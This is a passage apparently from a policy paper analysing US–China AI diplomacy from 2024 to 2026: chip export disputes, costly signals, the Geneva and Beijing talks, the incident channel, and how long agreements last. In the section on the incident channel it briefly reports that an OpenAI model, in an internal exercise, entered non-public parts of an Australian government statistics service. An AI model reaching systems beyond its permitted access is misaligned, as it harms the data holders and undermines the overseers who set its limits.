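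Chinese leaders may have learned that holding out works. Political Wire (December 2019) quoted a *New York Times* report that American officials had resisted Beijing's demand for tariff reductions and then relented, which Xi and his hardline supporters could see as vindication. *China's New Trade Negotiator, He Lifeng, Is Ready to Play Hardball* (Wei, 2025) reports that when a new trade war began in 2025, Xi's chief aim was to keep it from going like the last one.

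An AI limit could meet the same objections if it required China to pass specific laws by set dates or face American penalties. It would look less like an unequal treaty if the United States had to pass matching laws by the same dates. Publishing the text could also cause trouble. In *What killed US-China trade talks*, Susan Thornton, a former senior American diplomat, says Beijing does not want a public document to look as if someone is dictating terms to China. But American senators would want to see the terms before they voted.

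### The H20 chip

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker version of its best AI chips, to comply with American export controls on China. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. According to Fortune (2025), Chinese pressure probably contributed to the reversal, because Beijing had stopped exporting rare earths, the metals that many electronic products require.

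On 15 July Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained the policy on television. He said the United States would not sell China its best, second-best or third-best chip, but would sell enough of the fourth-best to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". OODA Loop notes that "addicted" has particular connotations in China, which fought two wars with Britain over the opium trade in the nineteenth century.

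On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the H20. The regulator said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions, and that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be located and shut down remotely (TRT World, 2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. On 10 August a social media account linked to the state broadcaster wrote that the H20 was neither advanced nor safe and that consumers could choose not to buy it, according to The Daily Star's *China's Nvidia pushback is only just beginning*.

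Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) publicly announced the summons. The evidence about motive is weaker. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* relays a *Financial Times* report that the cyberspace regulator and two economic ministries found Lutnick's statements "insulting" and therefore discouraged companies from buying the H20. The same agencies were already promoting Chinese chips, so the insult may have been a reason for the decision or an excuse for it.

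Later events suggest that the insult was not the main reason. In January 2026 the United States allowed sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. In May, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) noted that Washington had reportedly approved around ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but Nvidia had not delivered any. By then Lutnick's remark was ten months old, and nobody could dismiss the H200 as a fourth-best chip in the same way.

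The Fudan researchers offer several other explanations. American rules required the H200s to pass through the United States for testing, which made China more worried about tampering and backdoors. The American government also took a share of the revenue, and Chinese companies were making more of their own chips and accounted for over 41 per cent of AI accelerator shipments in China in 2025. The researchers blame American licensing conditions for some of the delay, while Trump said the Chinese wanted to develop their own chips.

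Officials in this dispute appear to have distrusted the supplier, rather than feared that colleagues would punish them for trusting it. These accounts contain no sign that buying chips would have endangered Xi. Citizens played little part, although state media encouraged them to see the H20 as unsafe.

The dispute matters for AI agreements because the functions that alarmed the Chinese regulator could also help inspectors. A chip that reports its location is harder to smuggle, and it could show whether a country was assembling an undeclared data centre. After the H20 dispute, Chinese officials would probably see such a function in an American chip as a tool for spying or sabotage. Engineers from both countries might have to design the monitoring equipment together and let each side examine it. China would still have to accept similar monitoring of its own chips, because a limit that covered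 only Nvidia chips would miss a growing part of China's computing power.

### Surveys of Chinese opinion and their limits

Chinese citizens can distrust the United States and still favour agreements with it. For example, mainland adults in the recent survey on the trade war were willing to deal but not to back down. Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce on 30 October 2025, at about the time the survey began, so most respondents probably answered while official coverage of the United States was relatively calm. They might have been less willing to deal during a dispute like the one in May 2019.

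Respondents may also hide their views. The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick measured this with list experiments, in which one group sees a list of harmless statements and another sees the same list plus a sensitive one. Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on the sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 60 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement. When asked directly, more than 90 per cent of Chinese respondents expressed support for the Communist Party, but the list experiments implied support of between 50 and 70 per cent.

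Their experiments concerned the party, not the United States, and the bias in stated opinions about a foreign country could go either way. People who like America may hide it when state media are hostile, and people who dislike it may say less just after Xi has praised a summit. Censorship affects what people believe as well as what they admit, so a survey cannot easily separate a citizen's own distrust of Washington from distrust learned from the government.

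For a Chinese leader the distinction may not matter much from day to day, since people who won't share an opinion with a pollster are unlikely to protest over it by themselves. But hidden opinions can surface quickly once others start to protest, as they did shortly before the end of zero-Covid. Xi may therefore know less than an American president about how citizens would react to a concession.

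### Chinese explanations of American interest in AI talks

Before the official AI dialogue planned for September 2026, Chinese commentators mostly assumed that Washington wanted it for selfish reasons. A common view in state media and commentary, Asia Times (2026) reported, was that the United States wanted talks because it feared losing its lead. One columnist, Chen Xia, called the American approach a tactic for the November midterm elections and predicted that containment of China would become more obvious afterwards. He also thought Washington wanted global rules that would put other countries at a permanent disadvantage.

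*The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country. Xi said in July that AI must always remain under human control, but he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Washington gives national security as the reason for its export controls.

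American advocates of cooperation have made these critics' case somewhat easier to argue. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development and cooperation with China. It also said the United States should slow China's progress, partly by keeping its restrictions on chip sales. The Chinese foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's proposals a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

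The Fudan University researchers take a more moderate view. They noticed that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and wanted to spread American values through AI rules. But they think both countries have a real interest in keeping powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. They describe chips as the easiest test of each side's sincerity to verify. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, likewise told a Beijing security conference that the need for cooperation was growing.

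State media commentary is an imperfect guide to what Chinese leaders believe. Officials may allow harsh articles to improve their bargaining position, and they may let scholars sound friendlier to keep talks going. Beijing agreed to an AI incident channel in September, so this level of suspicion does not prevent an agreement that requires little of either side. A verified limit would require Chinese leaders to rely on American conduct for years, so their beliefs about American motives would matter much more.

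### The 1991 coup attempt and the killing of Sadat

Gorbachev and Sadat both made large concessions to a rival over the objections of their own officials, and both later faced violence. Their cases challenge the view that autocrats can concede freely. If the concessions caused the violence, other autocrats have good reason to be careful about conceding.

Part of the Soviet elite never accepted Gorbachev's trust in the West. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited tanks and artillery west of the Ural Mountains. Before Gorbachev signed it, the Soviet military moved thousands of weapons east of the Urals. It then claimed that several army divisions belonged to the navy and were exempt. The dispute lasted until June 1991. That month Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB, told a closed session of parliament that the CIA was recruiting Soviet citizens to damage the country from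 within.

In August Kryuchkov helped lead the attempt to overthrow Gorbachev, along with the defence minister, the interior minister, the prime minister and the vice-president. Gorbachev had signed a treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons less than three weeks earlier, on 31 July, so the attempt might look like a revolt against disarmament.

But the plotters acted the day before Gorbachev was due to sign a different treaty, which would have transferred much of Moscow's power to the Soviet republics. That treaty would have given them their most urgent reason to act even if he had never signed an arms treaty. Their public appeal concentrated on the country's disintegration and economic collapse, and they told foreign governments that they would honour existing international commitments, though perhaps only to calm the West. Gorbachev's foreign concessions probably made them angrier and less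 willing to trust him, but the breakup of the state explains the coup better.

Foreign policy played a more direct part in Sadat's death. Lieutenant Khalid Islambouli and other Islamist militants shot him at a military parade on 6 October 1981. Islambouli told interrogators he did it because Egypt's laws did not follow Islam, Sadat had made peace with the Jews, and Sadat had persecuted Muslim scholars. A month earlier, Sadat had ordered the arrest of more than 1,500 opponents, including Islambouli's brother.

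Peace with Israel was therefore one motive, but perhaps not a necessary one. The group's main ideologist, Muhammad Abd al-Salam Faraj, argued in a pamphlet that overthrowing irreligious rulers at home should come before fighting for Jerusalem. By that reasoning, Sadat would have been a target even without the treaty.

The killers also came from a small militant network with members in the army, not from the regime's elite. Sadat's vice-president, Hosni Mubarak, succeeded him and kept the peace treaty with Israel. Sadat's death is evidence that an autocrat who makes concessions can be in personal danger, but not that the people who run a one-party state will turn on him.

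The Soviet case is closer to China's, because the head of the security service and the defence minister turned against the leader who had appointed them. Xi has tried to prevent this by controlling the security apparatus and purging the military command. But two examples of leaders who met with violence don't show how common the danger is. Mao also made peace with the United States, despite some colleagues' doubts, and died in office of natural causes.

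### Signals of restraint

Governments may be able to make an agreement without much trust. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a workable pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Thorbecke sets a lower aim for the first talks, which is for each government to see enough of the other's fears and safety work not to assume the worst. But inspection can replace trust only for things that inspectors can see, and Chinese leaders cannot learn from it what the United States would do with a decisive advantage in AI.

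*Demonstrating Restraint* considers how the United States could make a believable promise not to use such an advantage to threaten other countries' survival. A promise is more believable if a government that did not mean it would lose something by making it. The paper distinguishes four kinds of cost, and the table gives an example of each.

| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
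| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | Damage to its reputation after a public vow |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a foreign base |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the money by keeping the promise | A deposit that it forfeits if it breaks the promise |

Sunk costs are a poor way for the United States to reassure China. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reassuring China prevents an attack and is worth 10 points to any American government. An aggressive government would also gain 20 points later by using its advantage against China. It would therefore spend up to 30 points on reassurance, while a peaceful government would spend up to 10, so China can't infer American intentions from the spending. A refundable deposit works better. If the government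 would forfeit more than 20 points by attacking China, even an aggressive government would be better off keeping its promise, and a peaceful one would get its money back.

The deposit would be hard to make large enough. If AI offered a gain of 200 points rather than 20, the deposit would have to exceed 200, and a country that AI had made enormously rich might hardly miss it. *Demonstrating Restraint* also warns that a government's aims can change when its personnel change or great power comes within reach. Several weaker measures together might still be enough, because China would be unsure whether the United States could gain such an advantage or would want to use it.

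American voters probably would not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, according to the paper, especially if breaking it seemed to benefit the United States, though it cites a 2025 survey experiment by Takei that found audience costs can make such assurances credible. A large deposit held abroad would probably be unpopular with voters from the start, since opponents could describe it as paying China to feel safe. It would be easier to defend if China had to make one too.

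The conflict is sharpest over chip sales. The Fudan researchers regard them as the best test of American sincerity, but most American voters want to ban sales of sensitive technology to China. A president who relaxed the export controls would lose support at home, and Chinese officials might find the gesture more convincing for that reason. But the more unpopular the policy, the more likely Congress would be to reverse it, and a reversal would leave Chinese officials more suspicious than before.

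Some gestures would be politically easier for a president. American officials could stop boasting about addiction and leadership when explaining their policies, though Bessent's boast may have helped him defend the talks at home. Washington could also restrict large domestic training runs for its own safety reasons. Many Americans who think AI is moving too fast might welcome that, and it would not look like a favour to Beijing. Hawks would still object that the United States had slowed down while China had not, so a president might have to make the restriction temporary and extend it only if China adopted a similar one.

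## What the US–China AI talks of 2024 to 2026 show

By December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed on talks, joint statements and a channel for reporting incidents. No American president had offered China a refundable deposit or a pause in large training runs. The agreed commitments are small, but they are the most direct evidence of how American and Chinese leaders negotiate over AI.

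### Four predictions

If voters constrain American leaders but not Chinese ones, the talks should show four patterns. For each pattern, the table gives the reason to expect it and the kind of evidence that would count against it.

| Prediction | Reason | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| China accepts limits more readily than the United States | Xi faces no voters who could punish a concession | China delays or refuses terms that Washington wants |
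| American concessions take forms that need no vote | A president who fears hawkish legislators keeps agreements away from them | A president asks Congress to approve a concession without having to |
| A president with a hawkish reputation gets further than one without | People at home believe a hawk who tells them a deal is safe | A president with a milder reputation secures as much or more |
| Domestic criticism causes retreats | A constrained leader gives way when people who can punish him object | Critics attack a commitment and the president keeps it |

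Some of these predictions are much easier to satisfy than others. American concessions on AI would probably bypass Congress even if presidents did not fear it, because few agreements need a Senate vote. The prediction about China is harder to satisfy, but the talks can show only the limits Xi chose to accept, not all the limits he could have accepted.

### Geneva and the nuclear statement, 2024

In November 2023 the US and China recognised the need for formal talks on AI, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called the meeting "constructive" (Xu and Yang, *Talks open window for cooperation*, 2024), but it produced no joint statement, cooperation project or new rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China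 AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. MacCarthy and Schonander cite the stalled Geneva meeting as a reason for each side to send senior officials together with technical experts.

Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" in Lima on 16 November 2024. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, writes that this took more than a year to negotiate. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) says it took so long because Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and because Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing would separate China from Russia.

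Sullivan has an interest in presenting the statement as hard-won, but his account still fits the argument poorly. The United States wanted a declaration that required almost nothing, and China, whose government does not answer to voters, held back. Russia's part in the delay also shows that an autocrat without an electorate may still have to satisfy a foreign partner.

The statement came eleven days after Trump won the presidential election, when Biden was leaving office and voters could no longer punish him for it. But his officials had sought it throughout the election year, and Sullivan does not mention American voters as an obstacle.

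### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's second administration held no official AI talks with China in its first year. Interest in talks grew in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that Mythos and another American model, GPT-5.5, had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades.

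Chinese officials at first suspected that Mythos was American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. According to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, they then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and deny them to China, leaving Chinese telecoms and infrastructure exposed. Lee thinks this gave Beijing a real incentive to support an agreement on misuse and crisis communication.

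Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. During the visit, Bessent said the two countries would set up an AI safety protocol, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May listed an initial Chinese order for 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, but did not mention AI. Two days later, China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

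Neither official account of the summit supports the claim, reported by some news aggregators, that Trump and Xi had signed an AI safety pact. In *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026), the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that the summit showed how little progress the two countries had made on AI.

The omission from the American fact sheet has at least two possible explanations. Trump's officials may have thought that talks with China about AI would look soft, or that voters cared more about aircraft and soybeans. The second is somewhat more likely, because Bessent had already discussed the talks on television.

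### Washington, September 2026

Chinese and US officials discussed AI at the eighth round of their trade consultations, shortly before Xi's state visit. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who is responsible for trade with the United States, led the Chinese delegation. Bessent concentrated on the incident channel, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

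Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Both governments then announced the incident channel and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese announcement, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, called it the "AI Dialogue". The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese text has "in November 2026".

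China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed the dialogue seventh in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), followed by two pandas for Zoo Atlanta. The ministry also said the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Foreign minister Wang Yi said the leaders had also agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

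Neither government accepted a restriction on what it could build. Trump said during the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Earlier that month he had told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins with AI wins", quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

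### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The Chinese summary of the September agreement had not listed that topic, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Trump told the gathering that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry reported that Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but its account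 describes no specific safety mechanism.

The main new outcome was the understanding on humans in military decisions, which Bessent described on television the next day. His description varied in scope. According to AsiaOne, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle by itself would violate the first version but perhaps not the other two. In 2024 the two governments had at least agreed on the same sentence about nuclear weapons.

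The AI dialogue has met at least once, in September. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for the next exchange. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so officials may count their discussions there as a session. Neither government appears to have reported a separate November session by 5 December.

### Was China readier to accept limits?

Xi has asked for cooperation more often than Trump. He called for shared rules and technical standards in Shanghai in July, and for human control of AI in Washington and Shenzhen. Chinese specialists made similar appeals before the Beijing summit. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called in January for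 the official dialogue to resume.

China's conduct fits the prediction less well. China took more than a year to agree to the nuclear statement. It accepted the incident channel much faster, in the same month that the proposal became public, but the United States had proposed it. The published record contains no Chinese offer to limit Chinese training runs or admit inspectors.

Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that Xi was free to accept the nuclear statement in 2023 but did not want to. That reply also weakens any later evidence for the argument, because by the same reasoning a quick Chinese signature may show only that the deal suited Beijing.

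The prediction was right about what the leaders said but wrong about the 2024 nuclear statement. The 2026 talks did not test it, because nobody is known to have proposed a limit that either country could accept or refuse.

### Were concessions kept away from Congress?

Every American commitment on AI took a form that needed no vote. Biden's officials went to Geneva and negotiated a statement. Trump's officials set up a dialogue and a channel, and announced an understanding. The planned military memorandum would not need a vote either.

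The administration's trade diplomacy worked the same way. Cory Combs of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, points to the new US–China Board of Investment, which Bessent will chair. Bessent said the board would keep "non-sensitive" Chinese investments from going to the government committee that screens foreign purchases for security risks. This gives the Treasury a way to welcome some Chinese investment without asking Congress to change the law.

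The prediction is therefore correct, but it is weak evidence for the argument, because even a president with no fear of Congress would not have asked senators to ratify an exchange of views. The evidence would be stronger if records showed that Trump or Biden had considered a binding limit and dropped it because he expected the Senate to refuse.

### Did the more hawkish president get further?

Trump obtained more than Biden did. Biden's talks led to a single session and a statement about nuclear weapons. Trump's led to a continuing dialogue, an incident channel and an understanding that covers military decisions in general. Trump's first official AI talks also came earlier, about 20 months into his second term, compared with about 40 months into Biden's term.

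However, AI changed greatly between the two presidencies. Chinese officials had no Mythos to worry about in May 2024, but by 2026 they had their own reason to want warnings about dangerous models. Both countries also wanted to preserve the truce that followed their 2025 trade war. Even a dovish president might have secured an incident channel in these conditions.

It is also hard to say which president had the more hawkish reputation. Biden introduced sweeping chip export controls in 2022, and Sullivan says he worked hard to keep the American lead in AI. Trump imposed very high tariffs on China but then approved sales of powerful chips. He showed Xi "unusual warmth" during the September summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

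Unlike Biden, Trump has the confidence of most Republicans on China. This probably made the talks easier to defend, and it is the part of the theory about hawks that best fits the case. But the two presidents dealt with different technology and different Chinese worries, so comparing them cannot show that reputation made the difference.

### Did criticism cause retreats?

No American president is known to have withdrawn an AI commitment to China because of criticism at home. Trump kept the dialogue and the channel, and added the military understanding, despite resistance in Congress to his wider policy on China. His warmth towards Xi also did him little visible political harm. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that might have attacked a Democrat for similar talks, judged mildly in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) that the Beijing meeting had produced few major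 new deals. Semafor found that the American debate over the AI talks did not divide neatly by party. Some sceptics thought a dialogue could backfire, and even those who saw value in it were wary of trusting China.

The best evidence for a retreat is a decision about chips. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The decision came less than two weeks after the midterm elections and followed press reports about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China called the accusation a smear.

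Embarrassment over Nvidia may have pushed the administration towards tighter controls, but the order of events also fits other explanations. Chen Xia, for example, had predicted tighter containment after the midterms. Hawkish voters would have welcomed the restrictions, so fear of them would not explain a delay until after the elections. Trump also kept the concession that had angered Congress most, which let China buy the H200 with a licence.

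Trump's political losses may have been small because voters and legislators do not mind friendly talks with China. He may also have offered so little that critics had nothing to attack, and would have offered more if he had not expected them to object. The public record does not support one explanation over the other, because a president who expects criticism can avoid it by offering less from the start, leaving no retreat to observe.

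### Other explanations

Trump resisted AI rules while Xi called for them, and neither accepted a limit. American elections could help explain this pattern, but there are at least five other explanations.

The simplest explanation is that Trump dislikes regulating AI. In Shenzhen he objected to global rules in general, including rules that would bind American allies, and said he worried that they would stifle the technology. A president whose main fear was looking weak towards Beijing would have had more reason to attack Chinese rules in particular. He also spoke 16 days after the midterms, when voters had just lost their best chance to punish his party, and he does not face re-election. As an illustration, assume there was a 60 per cent chance that a president who feared voters would reject global rules at that moment, and a 90 per cent chance that one who disliked regulation would. If an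 observer had thought the two explanations equally likely, the rejection should move them to 60 to 40 in favour of dislike of regulation. That is a modest shift, and a president can have both motives.

The American lead in AI is another reason. Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and any government that held this view would refuse a freeze. If China took the lead, and Beijing then stopped favouring global rules while Washington began to favour them, the lead would look like the real cause.

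Company interests are less consistent. American executives often give Chinese competition as a reason to keep developing AI quickly, and several attended the state dinner for Xi. But in September Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI also slowed his company's development and said that competitive pressure should not justify recklessness. In the week of the summit, OpenAI called for secure channels through which governments and infrastructure operators could share warnings about threats, so companies may have helped to bring about the incident channel. Sullivan notes that competing private American companies drive the technology, so any serious agreement will have to involve more people than arms control did.

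Verification is a problem for both countries. Sullivan points out that missiles and warheads have detectable signatures, while nobody can count algorithms or discover everything an algorithm can do. The same model can also serve scientists and soldiers. Limits on computing power would avoid some of this difficulty, because inspectors can count chips, but the methods for verifying such limits are immature. The difficulty of verification is probably the strongest explanation for why no binding limit exists, since it would deter a democracy and an autocracy alike. It does not explain why Xi sounds much keener on cooperation than Trump.

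China calls for cooperation on AI because it gains diplomatically from appearing responsible and gives up nothing when Xi says that humans should control AI. Rules that slowed every country would also suit one that was behind, provided it could still catch up. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) suggests that Beijing's broader language about stability was meant to extend the trade truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls.

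China also wants the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance, a position its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). It would have many supporters there. In July it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, according to Asia Times (2026). A call for global rules can therefore be both a sincere response to AI risk and a way to isolate Washington.

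Together, these explanations account for most of the record without involving voters. Neither side has a binding limit because verification methods are still immature, and the two leaders sound so different because of the American lead, Trump's preferences and China's diplomatic interests. Fear of voters could still have prevented more ambitious proposals, but only private records could show that.

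### Why the talks barely test the argument

The two governments have not agreed to any limit that would require a leader to give something up. The talks produced roughly five outcomes that required little of either leader: the Geneva meeting, the nuclear statement, the dialogue, the channel and the military understanding. Under the invented figures used earlier for joint statements, the odds that a leader is unconstrained would rise by a factor of only about 1.3, even if all five counted as independent evidence. A single verified limit on training would multiply those odds by 4.

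The incident channel could become a better test once officials decide what they must report. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The channel's published terms don't make clear whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing about this. American hawks might object to telling a rival about American companies' failures, while China's security services might object to reporting anything. The argument would gain real support if Chinese officials accepted a broad definition of reportable incidents and a US president rejected it after protests in Congress, but would lose some if China's security services blocked it.

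Trading chips for safety commitments would test both leaders more severely. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening export controls in exchange for an AI safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Most American voters want to ban sales of sensitive technology to China, so a president who offered this trade would take a political risk.

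But Beijing might not want the trade. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips. Lee describes a dispute inside China between officials who want more computing power quickly and security hawks who will accept American chips only temporarily. A Chinese refusal would therefore be weak evidence of whether Xi was free to accept limits on AI, unless he clearly wanted the chips.

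A clear test may be some time away. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects the process to take at least one to two years and to lead to technical exchanges, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures rather than a single arms-control treaty. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could use that meeting to define what counts as a reportable incident, or to settle whether their military understanding covers every decision or only major operations.

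## How long an AI agreement would last

Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor will decide whether to keep the understandings Trump has reached with Xi. According to premise 6, domestic constraints shorten the life of an agreement in democracies and autocracies alike. Political scientists have argued for three decades about which of the two keeps agreements more reliably. Most of their evidence comes from military alliances, which governments make with friends, so it applies only loosely to an AI agreement between rivals.

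### Do democracies keep their word?

Gaubatz (1996), in *Democratic states and commitment in international relations*, argued that democratic values and institutions should help governments keep their commitments, and found that military alliances between democracies had lasted longer. Many scholars used to consider democracies unreliable partners because voters change their minds. But a democratic government often has to persuade a legislature before it makes a serious promise, and officials then write the promise into laws and budgets, which a later leader has to undo in public. Open debate also lets foreign governments see who opposes a deal before they sign it.

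An agreement between the United States and China would join a democracy to an autocracy, so we can learn little about it from a finding about pairs of democracies. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) provides a more useful test. It examines bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001 and identifies when a new leader drew support from different social groups than the previous one. These changes were associated with decisions to abandon alliances before their planned end in autocracies, but had no effect in democracies. If the same holds for AI, premise 6 is right about autocracies but wrong about elections.

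Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, take the opposite view. Following foreign policy takes considerable effort for most citizens, while organised interest groups follow it closely. Each new government also wants to reward its own supporters. Together, these pressures can undo an earlier government's promises. Gartzke and Gleditsch think that democracies may sign formal alliances because their informal promises are less believable. They therefore tested whether allies intervened when needed, rather than how long alliances formally lasted.

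Democracies may also keep more of their promises because they make easier ones. In *Careful Commitments*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds found that democracies design their alliances to limit what they might have to do. Suppose a democracy keeps nine of ten easy promises and an autocracy keeps six of ten hard ones. The democracy has the better record, but we can't tell from it whether the democracy would keep a hard promise, such as giving up large training runs for a decade.

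The result on changes of leader is the strongest evidence against premise 6, because it directly measures the event that is supposed to make agreements less durable. But the data end in 2001, before the recent rise in hostility between American parties. They also cover alliances, and a new president has less to gain from abandoning an ally than from escaping a limit that helps a rival.

### What polarisation changes

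In *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, Myrick (2026) argues that polarisation is eroding democracies' traditional advantage in keeping commitments. Before the 2024 presidential election, she asked 4,000 Americans to imagine a crisis with a foreign adversary. Half read about a response by President Kamala Harris and half about a response by President Donald Trump. Respondents tended to approve of a policy from their own party's president and disapprove of the same policy from the other party's.

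A president whose supporters approve of almost anything the president does risks less by signing a deal with China. But a successor from the other party can cancel the deal without losing supporters, because they never liked it and will not punish the successor for breaking a promise the other party made.

American nuclear agreements since 1948 fit this account. As polarisation rose, the United States made fewer of them, chose less binding forms and kept existing ones less reliably. The trend cannot be attributed to polarisation alone, because over the same decades the Cold War ended, Russia broke some of its commitments and China became a more important military power.

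Foreign governments may discount American promises even before an election tests them. Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data* reports that polarisation among the American public lowers foreign trust in the United States whichever party is in power, so replacing a hostile president with a friendly one would not fully restore it. Chinese officials also have their own reasons to doubt American promises. A negotiator who expects a deal to last four years will concede less for it than one who expects it to last twenty.

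### When an autocracy changes hands

An agreement with China would not face the risk of regular elections, but it would face a change of leader that is harder to predict. Xi will turn 85 in 2038, so a 12-year agreement signed now would probably outlast his rule, and he has no obvious successor. According to the findings of Leeds and colleagues, the risk depends on whose support the next leader needs. A successor who relied on the same party officials, generals and security chiefs would have less reason to abandon Xi's commitments than one who came to power by defeating them.

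Some agreements have survived a change of leadership and others have not. After its 1979 revolution, Iran left the Central Treaty Organization, a pro-Western alliance that the Shah had supported. In Egypt, Mubarak relied on much the same army as Sadat and kept the peace with Israel. Russia took over the START treaty after the Soviet Union collapsed, even though its new leaders had very different supporters, perhaps because they could not afford another arms race.

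Naval arms control is a closer parallel to AI. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size and guns of warships that nobody had yet built, so Finke treats it as a precedent for limits on future AI systems. Japan's navy gained influence over policy in the early 1930s, and in 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave. The treaty ended because power had shifted among Japan's elites, without an election bringing in a new party.

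### Four forms of American promise

American presidents can choose between several legal forms for an agreement, and the form determines who has to approve it. The Congressional Research Service (2015) explains that an act of Congress can authorize binding agreements other than treaties. The table also lists two forms that a president can use alone.

| Form | Who must consent | Who can end it | Example |
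|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting | In practice the president, though the Constitution does not say | New START |
| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in each house, before or after the talks | Usually the president, but only Congress can repeal the laws that carry it out | The North American Free Trade Agreement |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | Nobody outside the executive, though the president must report it to Congress | The president | The 1981 accords that freed American hostages in Iran |
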